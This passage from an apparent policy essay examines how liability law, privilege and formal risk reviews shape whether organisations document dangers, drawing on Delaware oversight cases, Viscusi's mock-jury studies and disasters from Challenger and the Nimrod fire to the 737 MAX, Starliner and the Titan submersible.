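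The directors also argued that later events had proved them right, since no better deal had gone through in the following months and holders of 70 per cent of the shares had voted for the sale. Horsey rejected this argument because he judged the decision on what the directors could have known when they made it. That principle should protect careful directors from hindsight, but here it prevented the directors from using a good result to excuse their carelessness. One of the two dissenting judges called the majority's opinion a "comedy of errors". The decision doesn't show that a better meeting would have got shareholders more money.

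In 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many companies did so. Companies cannot exempt directors who act in bad faith, so shareholders' lawyers have had more reason to argue that a board's failure went beyond carelessness.

### The duty to watch for trouble

Directors can also be liable for problems that never came to them for a decision. In 1996 a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, reviewing a settlement involving the health care company Caremark, described a duty to make sure information about wrongdoing reaches the board. Delaware judges now treat an "utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists" as bad faith. Directors who have a reporting system can still be liable if they ignore the red flags it raises.

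In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. According to the complaint, ten tests at the company in 2014 found listeria, a bacterium that can kill. Managers knew, but that year's board minutes did not mention the results. The September minutes recorded only that a sanitation audit had gone well. Early in 2015 Blue Bell began recalling products, and three people died in the outbreak.

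The lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety controls, and directors are not liable merely because controls work badly. Strine agreed that the board needed only to make an effort, but saw no sign that it had. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors also pointed to government inspections of their plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the judges rejected this defence, because a company can comply with regulations on paper without its board monitoring anything.

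The next major case followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed everyone on board. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed shareholders to pursue Boeing's directors both for having no system to oversee aircraft safety and for ignoring a red flag. None of the board's committees had specific responsibility for safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general, but never mentioned "safety" in connection with the MAX between its development and its grounding. (How Boeing's engineers reviewed the aircraft is a separate question.)

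Shareholders had obtained many of Boeing's documents before the ruling. The law firm Weil (2021) highlighted Zurn's inference that if those documents contained no evidence clearing the directors, none existed. A judge may therefore conclude, like the child protection reviewers who find a form missing, that directors never discussed what nobody wrote down. In a version of its advice for a Columbia Law School blog, Weil Gotshal (2021) told directors to document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders.

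Neither ruling established that the directors had broken the law. At that stage judges assume the facts in a complaint are true, and Boeing's case never went to trial, because insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Mondaq (2021) quotes Zurn calling oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" to win on. Zurn let the lawsuit continue against the directors, who had heard too little about safety, but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, who ran the company. Such claims belong to the company, and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue them.

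A board could fill the gaps that Strine listed with one agenda item every quarter, so directors have a stronger reason to get safety into the minutes than to discuss it well. Even a routine agenda item might have helped at Blue Bell, though, because if managers had been required to report test results, the directors could have learned of the listeria about a year before the first recall.

### Fines, regulations and clinical guidelines

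Federal judges in the United States can reduce a convicted company's fine if the company had an effective compliance programme. The US Sentencing Guidelines give each company a culpability score, which starts at five and sets the recommended fine as a multiple of a base amount. An effective programme takes off three points. If nothing else changes the score, the recommended fine falls from 1–2 times the base amount to 0.4–0.8 times. The guidelines require companies to implement and enforce the programme, so a written manual alone should not qualify.

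Judges almost never grant the reduction for compliance programmes. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, counted 11 recipients among nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced over about three decades. Good programmes may still help companies by preventing offences or persuading prosecutors not to bring charges, and the count does not include those companies.

Federal agencies must justify regulations with a record too. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can strike down a decision as arbitrary, and they generally ignore reasons that government lawyers offer afterwards. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the road safety agency NHTSA, which had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. NHTSA had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied the agency's history, later argued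 that defeats in court pushed it away from writing safety rules and towards ordering recalls, which were easier to defend.

A few American states have tried giving doctors a safe harbour in malpractice law, a rule that protects people who can show they followed a specified procedure. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in several specialties use approved clinical guidelines as a defence but barred patients from using them to prove negligence. Doctors rarely invoked the rule. In 2014 Kachalia and colleagues applied a hypothetical safe harbour to 266 past claims in Oregon and judged that it would have changed the result in about 1 per cent. They thought it might do more good by encouraging doctors to follow the guidelines. Studies of malpractice reform suggest that doctors mostly fear the lawsuit, not the damages. If so, a defence that works only in court will not reassure them much.

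### When judges accept a procedure without examining it

Documented procedures have often helped employers more than they have helped convicted companies or doctors. American civil rights law forbids discrimination but gives employers little guidance on how to prevent it, and many responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of such procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. By 1999 judges did so in more than 35 per cent of trial court opinions.

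In one New York case from 2000, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these features and still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to measure how much this helped employers. Its results imply that an employee who otherwise had an even chance of winning at least something would have a 25 per cent chance if the judge relied on one procedure without examining it. The chance would be 23 per cent if the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate, so an unexamined procedure helped the employer nearly as much.

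Judges may sometimes decide for the employer first and cite the procedures afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. But their data come only from written opinions, and some judges may have left a procedure unexamined because the employee's case was weak and her lawyer had barely challenged it.

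The usual reply to this kind of criticism is that judges are poorly placed to assess the substance of management, because they see a single dispute after it has gone wrong and have no particular skill in designing personnel systems. That reasoning, which also underlies the business judgment rule, is persuasive about how much Trans Union was worth but much less so about a policy that sends complaints to the alleged harasser. In a 1986 case, Mississippi Power & Light said that its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman. The judge needed no expertise in management to read the rule, find that her promotion would not have broken it, and note that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there.

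Judges assessing whether a procedure works could also look at what it commits the employer to. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans with specific goals and timetables that employers had to answer for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and evaluations did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book on the subject, leaves open the wider question of when symbolic procedures might be effective.

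### Punished for doing the sums

Analyzing a danger can hurt a company more in court than not analyzing it. In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey calculated how much preventing deaths from fuel fires would be worth to the company. He valued a life at $200,000 and arrived at $2.20 for each new car, adding that a human death was "really beyond value". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard about the memo in a case brought by six people who were burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that GM could have removed the risk by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later reduced to about $1.1 billion.

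The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought that juries were punishing companies for having done an analysis at all. *Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) reported an experiment with almost 500 jury-eligible people. They read about a car maker that could have prevented ten deaths by changing an electrical system, for $400 a vehicle or $40 million in total. It made the change only after a court had awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The groups differed in what they read about the company's earlier analysis. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results along with those of a follow-up with 206 people, which supplied the last two rows of this table.

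| What the company had done | Mock jurors favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the level of court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
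| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued a life at $3 million was right, by the regulator's method, to leave the design alone, because the change cost $40 million and the ten lives it would have saved were worth $30 million. Mock jurors gave that company the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that they treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The company that explained the purpose of its studies did better, but the median award against it was the same as if it had never done any. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, also gave mock jurors model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, but they could not or would not follow them.

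In an earlier article, Viscusi attributed the results to hindsight bias. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight could not explain why the versions produced different awards. People may instead have objected to a company that weighed lives against money. MacCoun also warned that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary citizens, though MacCoun cites a reanalysis in which judges and jurors showed about equal hindsight bias.

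The mock jurors may also have had a better case than Viscusi allows. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, which supports those who thought the company's figure of $3 million was too low. At that value, the ten lives were worth $91 million, and the company should have changed the design.

The GM verdict is weak evidence for a similar reason. Viscusi recalculated Ivey's figure at $7 million per life. Preventing 55 deaths a year would have been worth $385 million, or $77 for each of the five million cars GM made annually, about nine times the cost of moving the tank. The jury was therefore punishing a company whose analysis had reached the wrong answer, and the verdict doesn't show how the jury would have treated a sound analysis.

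Viscusi believes that verdicts like this taught car makers to stop writing things down. In 2014 GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it had linked to at least 13 deaths. It had told its officials to avoid words such as "defect", and the 315-page report it commissioned mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Fear of juries could plausibly explain this silence, but a company also has simpler reasons to avoid the subject, such as the cost of a recall.

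Viscusi proposed a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks using the federal government's methods and its value for a life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present the analysis in court, but the injured person's lawyers could not introduce it on their own. A company that left out a feature its analysis favoured would get no protection.

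This protection would encourage companies to estimate costs and benefits, but also to reach the answer that suits them. With a life valued at $9.1 million, an analyst who expected four deaths instead of ten would put the benefit of the electrical change at $36.4 million, just below its cost, and the company would be protected. Viscusi suggests that companies could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval, which would help if its staff had the time and information to question the estimates.

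### Keeping the analysis out of court

Ivey's memo became dangerous to GM because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. In federal courts, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the limits of discovery. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets shareholders in the state's companies request certain records before they sue. In 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, but judges can order a company that has not kept minutes to produce substitutes, which gives boards another reason to keep them.

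The main exception to discovery is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981) the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. A related federal rule partly protects documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Lawyers therefore often commission sensitive reviews themselves, so that the engineers or consultants report to them and the company can argue that the report was part of its legal advice.

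Involving lawyers does not always keep information confidential. Privilege covers what an employee told the lawyer, but the employee may still have to testify about what she knew. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the judge found that the bank would have wanted much the same one for business reasons.

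Secrecy also has drawbacks for the company, which usually cannot show a jury the flattering parts of a privileged review and withhold the rest. Lawyers who want to preserve the privilege have reason to limit who reads the report, which may keep it from the engineers who could fix the problem.

### Why it can pay not to look

Together these rules encourage organisations to document their care but not the dangers they know about. A Delaware board needs to show that it receives safety reports, but a report warning of a serious defect is a red flag that counts against the board if it does nothing. A cautious lawyer might suggest describing a thorough safety discussion in general terms in the minutes and putting the engineers' worst estimates in a privileged file.

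Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its product has a dangerous flaw. A study to find out would cost $1 million, and fixing the flaw would cost $30 million. Lawsuits over an unfixed flaw would cost $20 million if the manufacturer never did the study, but $100 million if the victims could prove that it knew.

If the company does not study the product, it expects to lose 0.2 × 20, or $4 million. If it studies the product without privilege, it will have to fix any flaw it finds to avoid the $100 million, so it expects to spend 1 + 0.2 × 30, or $7 million. A company that cares only about money will not do the study. Privilege removes the pressure to fix a flaw, because the company can leave it alone and still face only the $20 million. This lowers the expected cost of the study to 1 + 0.2 × 20, or $5 million, but makes customers no safer.

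The result changes if courts also penalize companies heavily for never looking. Suppose ignorance costs $40 million instead of $20 million. Not looking now has an expected cost of $8 million, so the company is better off studying the product and fixing any flaw for $7 million. Privilege makes no difference, because a company that hides its study appears never to have done one and would have to pay the $40 million. The heavy penalty for knowing gives the company a reason to fix what it finds, but the company will not start looking unless ignorance costs it more than $35 million.

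Many companies test their products because they do not want to hurt anyone, and would do so whatever the penalties. For the others, the Delaware oversight cases increase the legal risk of not knowing about defects, but that risk falls on directors who have no reporting system at all. The cases affect a manager deciding whether to test an ignition switch only if the board asks about ignition switches.

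## What did formal risk reviews do before major technological failures?

Formal risk reviews mostly recorded a decision to go ahead, and did little to test it, before four of the best-documented technological disasters: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a fire aboard a British Nimrod aircraft, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to write dangers down, but in two of these cases engineers had written the danger down and the people who gave final approval never heard about it.

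Useful questions about each disaster are whether anyone had documented the hazard, who wrote the review and who paid for it, whether the reviewers could stop the decision, and how people used the document afterwards. Most of the answers come from official inquiries, whose members knew the outcome and so probably found the warnings clearer than the original recipients did.

### Eight years of warnings about a seal

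Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters because the cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

NASA reviewed every shuttle flight in stages. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, certified in writing that they were ready. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reviewed the certificate, the shuttle programme's manager reviewed their conclusions, and a NASA associate administrator chaired a final review about two weeks before launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger's final flight.

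Engineers had documented the hazard since 1977, when Thiokol pumped water into a booster case at high pressure and saw the joint open slightly, although its analysis had predicted that the joint would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to them. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. It moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA could use such a part only with a waiver, and an official at headquarters signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight.

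By then the rings had started coming back damaged. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. For a time NASA relied on that margin of 0.005 inches. Then, on a flight in April 1985, gas ate away 0.171 inches of a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle. That was almost twice the calculated maximum, and the ring had never sealed.

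Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers have solved a problem or can explain why it will not recur. He waived it for six flights in a row. He argued that the prelaunch air-pressure test had been too weak to reveal the bad seal, and that a higher-pressure test would fix this. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too.

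The test may have been making the damage worse, because its high-pressure air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could then shoot through the holes. After Marshall raised the test pressure for the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage at that joint rose from 12 to 56 per cent. At 200 pounds it reached 88 per cent. Thiokol had also changed its putty in 1983, which may explain part of the rise. Mulloy agreed under questioning that the test could cause the holes, but the higher pressure ensured that the joint passed the test.

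Before the Challenger accident, information about risk was lost as it moved up the organisation. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, Marshall's managers discussed an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a danger. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring damage problem as closed in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The system showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. The review paperwork for that flight was several inches thick and did not mention the O-rings.

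### One evening in January

On 27 January, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch with the joint below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so for part of the evening the engineers had in effect stopped the launch.

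Thiokol's managers then talked in private for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that the company had always had to show its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to show they would fail, and he couldn't. The engineers' evidence had not changed, but the burden of proof had shifted to those who opposed the launch.

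Thiokol reversed its recommendation, and Marshall's managers asked for the new one in writing. At five the next morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold but that the two organisations had settled the matter. They showed him the signed fax. Lucas later cited it to explain why he had not alerted the officials in charge of the launch, who never learned of the dispute. The request for a signature may have been routine, since Mulloy said that the same Thiokol manager signed all such documents, but the signature reassured Lucas, who might otherwise have objected.

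The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had backed down to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol certified the boosters, but it depended on NASA, which wanted to fly them, for a contract that NASA had estimated at $800 million.

### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she expected a case of corporate misconduct. She worked through 122,000 pages of NASA material and the Commission's interviews, and examined the three most controversial apparent violations in depth. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. The Commission had treated "waiving" a requirement as reckless during its hearings, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure with its own paperwork.

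In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found some damage, analysed it and decided it was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. The next flight's damage then looked normal unless it was clearly worse. She describes this as "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in which no one decided at any single step to gamble with lives. When a Commission member suggested to Mulloy that the limit on acceptable damage had risen as the damage grew, he agreed.

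The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared the process to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next attempt seem safer. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers had test results and analyses that convinced them it was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, offers some support for both views. In July 1985 he warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". But he testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning those earlier flights had covered.

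Enforcing the rules might have saved the crew if managers broke them, but if managers followed them, more procedure would probably have produced more waivers. Vaughan seems mostly right that the managers followed the rules, though they did not follow every one. NASA required its staff to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's manager, and nobody told him about this one.

A record of safe flights is also weaker evidence than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38 per cent (0.96^24).

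### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Royal Air Force made a similar inference about its Nimrods. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel aboard died. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 made this possible.

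Between 2001 and 2005 the Nimrod had gone through a safety case review that should have found those flaws. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts, and the Ministry of Defence's project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

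Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister whom the defence secretary asked to investigate, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. London Review of Books quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes him as saying that this assumption turned the work into a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. People who already believe the conclusion have little reason to look hard for evidence against it, and the outside adviser did not make up for this.

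Shuttle managers had to approve each launch, but the Nimrods stayed in service throughout their risk review, so the reviewers could finish late or do the work badly without anyone having to ground an aircraft.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces a passage giving Haddon-Cave's view that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It is easier to accept that it would have identified the risk than that it would have prevented the loss. According to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, his report also accused the ministry of sacrificing safety to cut costs, and such a ministry might have read an accurate warning and put off the repair.

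The safety case did not protect the people who produced it from blame. Haddon-Cave held ten individuals at the ministry and the two companies responsible. With a well-argued one, at least some of them could have shown that they had taken the danger seriously.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion struck the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig while its crew was completing a well for the oil company BP. Eleven crew members died, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

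BP had filed a plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf, dated 30 June 2009, and the federal government had approved it. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* points out that the plan lists walruses and sea otters among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though neither lives there. The plan ran to nearly 600 pages, mostly lists, phone numbers and blank forms, according to a marine scientist quoted in Grist (2010). Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus!* reports that BP had borrowed from an older plan for Arctic drilling, and that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had filed nearly identical plans. PEER and the Center for Progressive Reform are campaigning organisations, but the claim about walruses is easy to check.

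The plan did not cover how to stop a blowout in deep water. BP's spokesman told ProPublica that it dealt only with cleaning up, and that another document would cover how to "kill a well". Separating the two is reasonable, but he was unsure whether the material on killing a well was in one document or several.

Environmental review of the well itself had been light. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, used a categorical exclusion to exempt projects in that part of the Gulf from detailed study. It could refuse an exploration plan, but it had only 30 days to decide and no detailed study to base a refusal on. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* judged that the same project would probably have faced closer scrutiny in the eastern Gulf.

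The sociologist Lee Clarke had described such plans a decade earlier in *Mission Improbable* (1999), where he calls them fantasy documents. According to Guillén (2001), Clarke argues that organisations in dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and oil transport, make unrealistic plans to reassure people that they can handle an emergency. His cases include the plans companies made before the Exxon Valdez spill for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska.

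BP's plan fits the part of his theory about events that nobody can manage, because it described a response that no one knew how to carry out. *Contingency Planning*, an article on the lessons of the spill, notes that once the blowout preventer had failed, nobody had the technology to contain a pressurised leak a mile down. It also contrasts the rig crew's regular fire drills, which probably saved lives, with the plan for the worst possible spill, which nobody seems to have tested at full scale.

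The part about reassuring the public fits less well. BP's spokesman called the plan an internal document, so it can't have reassured many outsiders before the spill. If PEER is right that no regulator seriously read it, its contents reassured nobody. The plan mattered because BP had filed it and the government had approved it. Clarke told Grist that such documents "let everybody get through the day", which describes the officials and managers better than the public.

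The walruses do not prove his point either, because they are a sign of carelessness. BP could have corrected the errors about wildlife in an afternoon and still had no way to stop the leak. More seriously, BP did not plainly admit that nobody could contain a blowout at that depth. That admission would not have helped a clean-up crew, but it would have mattered to an official deciding whether to let BP drill.

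### Boeing employees checking Boeing's software

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* traces both crashes to MCAS, new flight control software that Boeing had added to stop the nose rising too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor failed. The shareholders' lawsuit against Boeing's directors was about what the board knew, but the safety review had gone wrong well below the board.

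The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates some of that work to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress. Boeing pays employees called authorised representatives to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The House Transportation Committee (2020) called this an inherent conflict of interest. Business Jet Traveler gives an example from the committee's final report. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty data. The FAA did not hear of these concerns, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

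According to the committee's report, as quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. AirlineGeeks adds that Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing never fully assessed how a mistaken activation would look to the pilots, many of whom did not know the software existed. NASA managers had classified the joint correctly but did not believe the classification, and they kept treating the second O-ring as a backup, whereas Boeing's incorrect classification of MCAS gave people less reason to examine it further.

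The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Congress had created the delegation programme, so members of Congress had some reason to stress how Boeing and the FAA had run it. The FAA's head told lawmakers that the certification system was not broken.

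Boeing and the FAA had certified that the 737 MAX met all the safety regulations. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said the plane was "compliant and not safe", according to *U.S. House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures*. Before letting the plane fly again, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors.

### The flights that nobody plotted

Accident investigators, like those who inquire into children's deaths, see only the cases that went wrong, not the dangerous projects that reviewers stopped. We therefore can't conclude from four disasters that reviews are useless.

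On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers made the mistake of looking at temperatures only for the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F. The Rogers Commission later looked at all 24 earlier flights.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

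All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 warm flights. The last column is needed to see this, because the middle column alone shows four damaged cold flights and three damaged warm ones, which suggests that temperature made little difference. If temperature had not mattered, and seven of the 24 flights had been damaged at random, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

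The figure exaggerates how clear the evidence was at the time, because the Commission set the dividing line between cold and warm after the accident. Boisjoly had admitted that evening that he could not quantify his fears. Aerossurance notes that it is unclear whether anyone had collected all the data in one place, but Thiokol and NASA had a year to collect it after the cold flight of January 1985.

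Accident reports provide data for only the middle column of a table like this one. They can show how a warning got lost, as when 18 pages were condensed into one chart, but not how often reviews catch a danger in time. To learn that, researchers need cases in which a review led someone to stop.

### An empty capsule

On 5 June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight planned to last eight days. Engineers could not explain its thruster problems well enough to be confident that it would bring the crew home safely.

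Managers disagreed for weeks. Steve Stich, who ran NASA's commercial crew programme, said the teams were "very split", according to Inverse (2024). The Space Review describes a debate about whether there was enough data to make a good decision, with most people saying they needed more work. The decision then went to an agency-level review, which NASA (2024) described as the place for presenting formal dissents. On 24 August every NASA organisation that took part in the poll favoured bringing Starliner back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024). Bill Nelson, NASA's head, linked the choice to the two lost shuttles and a culture in which information could not "come forward".

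Starliner landed safely in September, though its crew module had a new propulsion failure on the way down. NASASpaceflight (2026) treats that failure as confirmation that NASA was right to return it without its crew. What NASA knew in August is a better justification, since an uneventful landing would not have made the decision wrong.

Managers also had an advantage that Challenger's did not, because a capsule from another company, SpaceX, could bring the astronauts home. The astronauts had to wait until March 2025, but NASA could say no without abandoning them or the mission's main results. People are probably more willing to listen to doubts when acting on them requires little sacrifice.

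NASA's own investigators later reported yelling in meetings, staff berating safety engineers on muted microphones, and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Stich had said in 2024 that he would not call the debate heated. NASA did not initially classify the flight as a mishap, although the cost was more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for the most serious class. Jared Isaacman, who now leads the agency, blamed concern for the programme's reputation. He also said that Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did, according to KQ2. New leaders have an incentive to be frank about their predecessors' mistakes, but these findings are specific and embarrassing to NASA itself. NASA therefore approved the crewed flight without understanding the capsule well enough, and later decided against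 using it to return the crew.

### A submersible without a certificate

OceanGate avoided outside review of its Titan submersible, which imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people aboard died, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive and Titan's designer. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) summarises the official inquiry, which concluded that the deaths were preventable.

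No independent body had certified Titan's carbon-fibre hull. PortNews reports that OceanGate had not investigated structural anomalies from earlier dives and had suppressed staff safety concerns. The Jerusalem Post reports that the makers had rated Titan's window for 650 metres, while the company took it to about 3,800, almost six times as deep. This mismatch does not show that the window failed, but an outside examiner would probably have noticed it quickly, unlike the slow accumulation of damage in NASA's O-rings.

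OceanGate could operate like this partly because the rules for new kinds of submersible had gaps, and it ran its dives under a research-vessel label that investigators criticised. Rush ignored warnings and would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived, according to Michigan Public (2025). Certification might not have prevented the loss of Titan, since the Nimrod and the 737 MAX both went through formal approval. But Rush seems to have thought certification might get in his way, and nobody seems to have had that fear about the Nimrod's safety case.

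### What let a review stop something

Documenting a hazard was not enough to prevent failure, since NASA knew about the problem with Challenger's joint for eight years. Having some independent reviewers was not enough either. QinetiQ advised on the Nimrod as an outsider, and the FAA's experts did not work for Boeing.

Challenger and Starliner differ most clearly in how managers responded to inconclusive evidence. In both cases, engineers worried about a fault they did not fully understand, but they could not prove it would kill anyone. Thiokol's managers treated the lack of proof as permission to launch, while NASA's managers in 2024 treated it as a reason not to put people aboard. A review that puts the burden of proof on the objectors will rarely stop anything, because the most worrying faults are often the ones engineers cannot yet explain.

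Whether objections reached the decision-maker also mattered. In 1986 the launch officials heard none of the objections, and Lucas heard only that a concern had been raised and resolved. In 2024 the officials who disagreed could make their case at the meeting where the decision was made. One success is weak evidence, and having an easy alternative to Starliner may have mattered as much as either of these features.

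Limits agreed in advance can also help, provided they are binding. Mulloy's most reasonable complaint on the night before the launch was that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones. Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, testified that he would not have launched if NASA's launch criteria had included a 53°F minimum, though he said this with hindsight. Weather in the booster recovery area was outside its limit that night, but that limit was only advisory and NASA went ahead. Still, the same managers had called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high crosswinds, and there is no sign that anyone first had to prove the wind would destroy the shuttle.

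## Which arrangements protect people and improve judgment at once?

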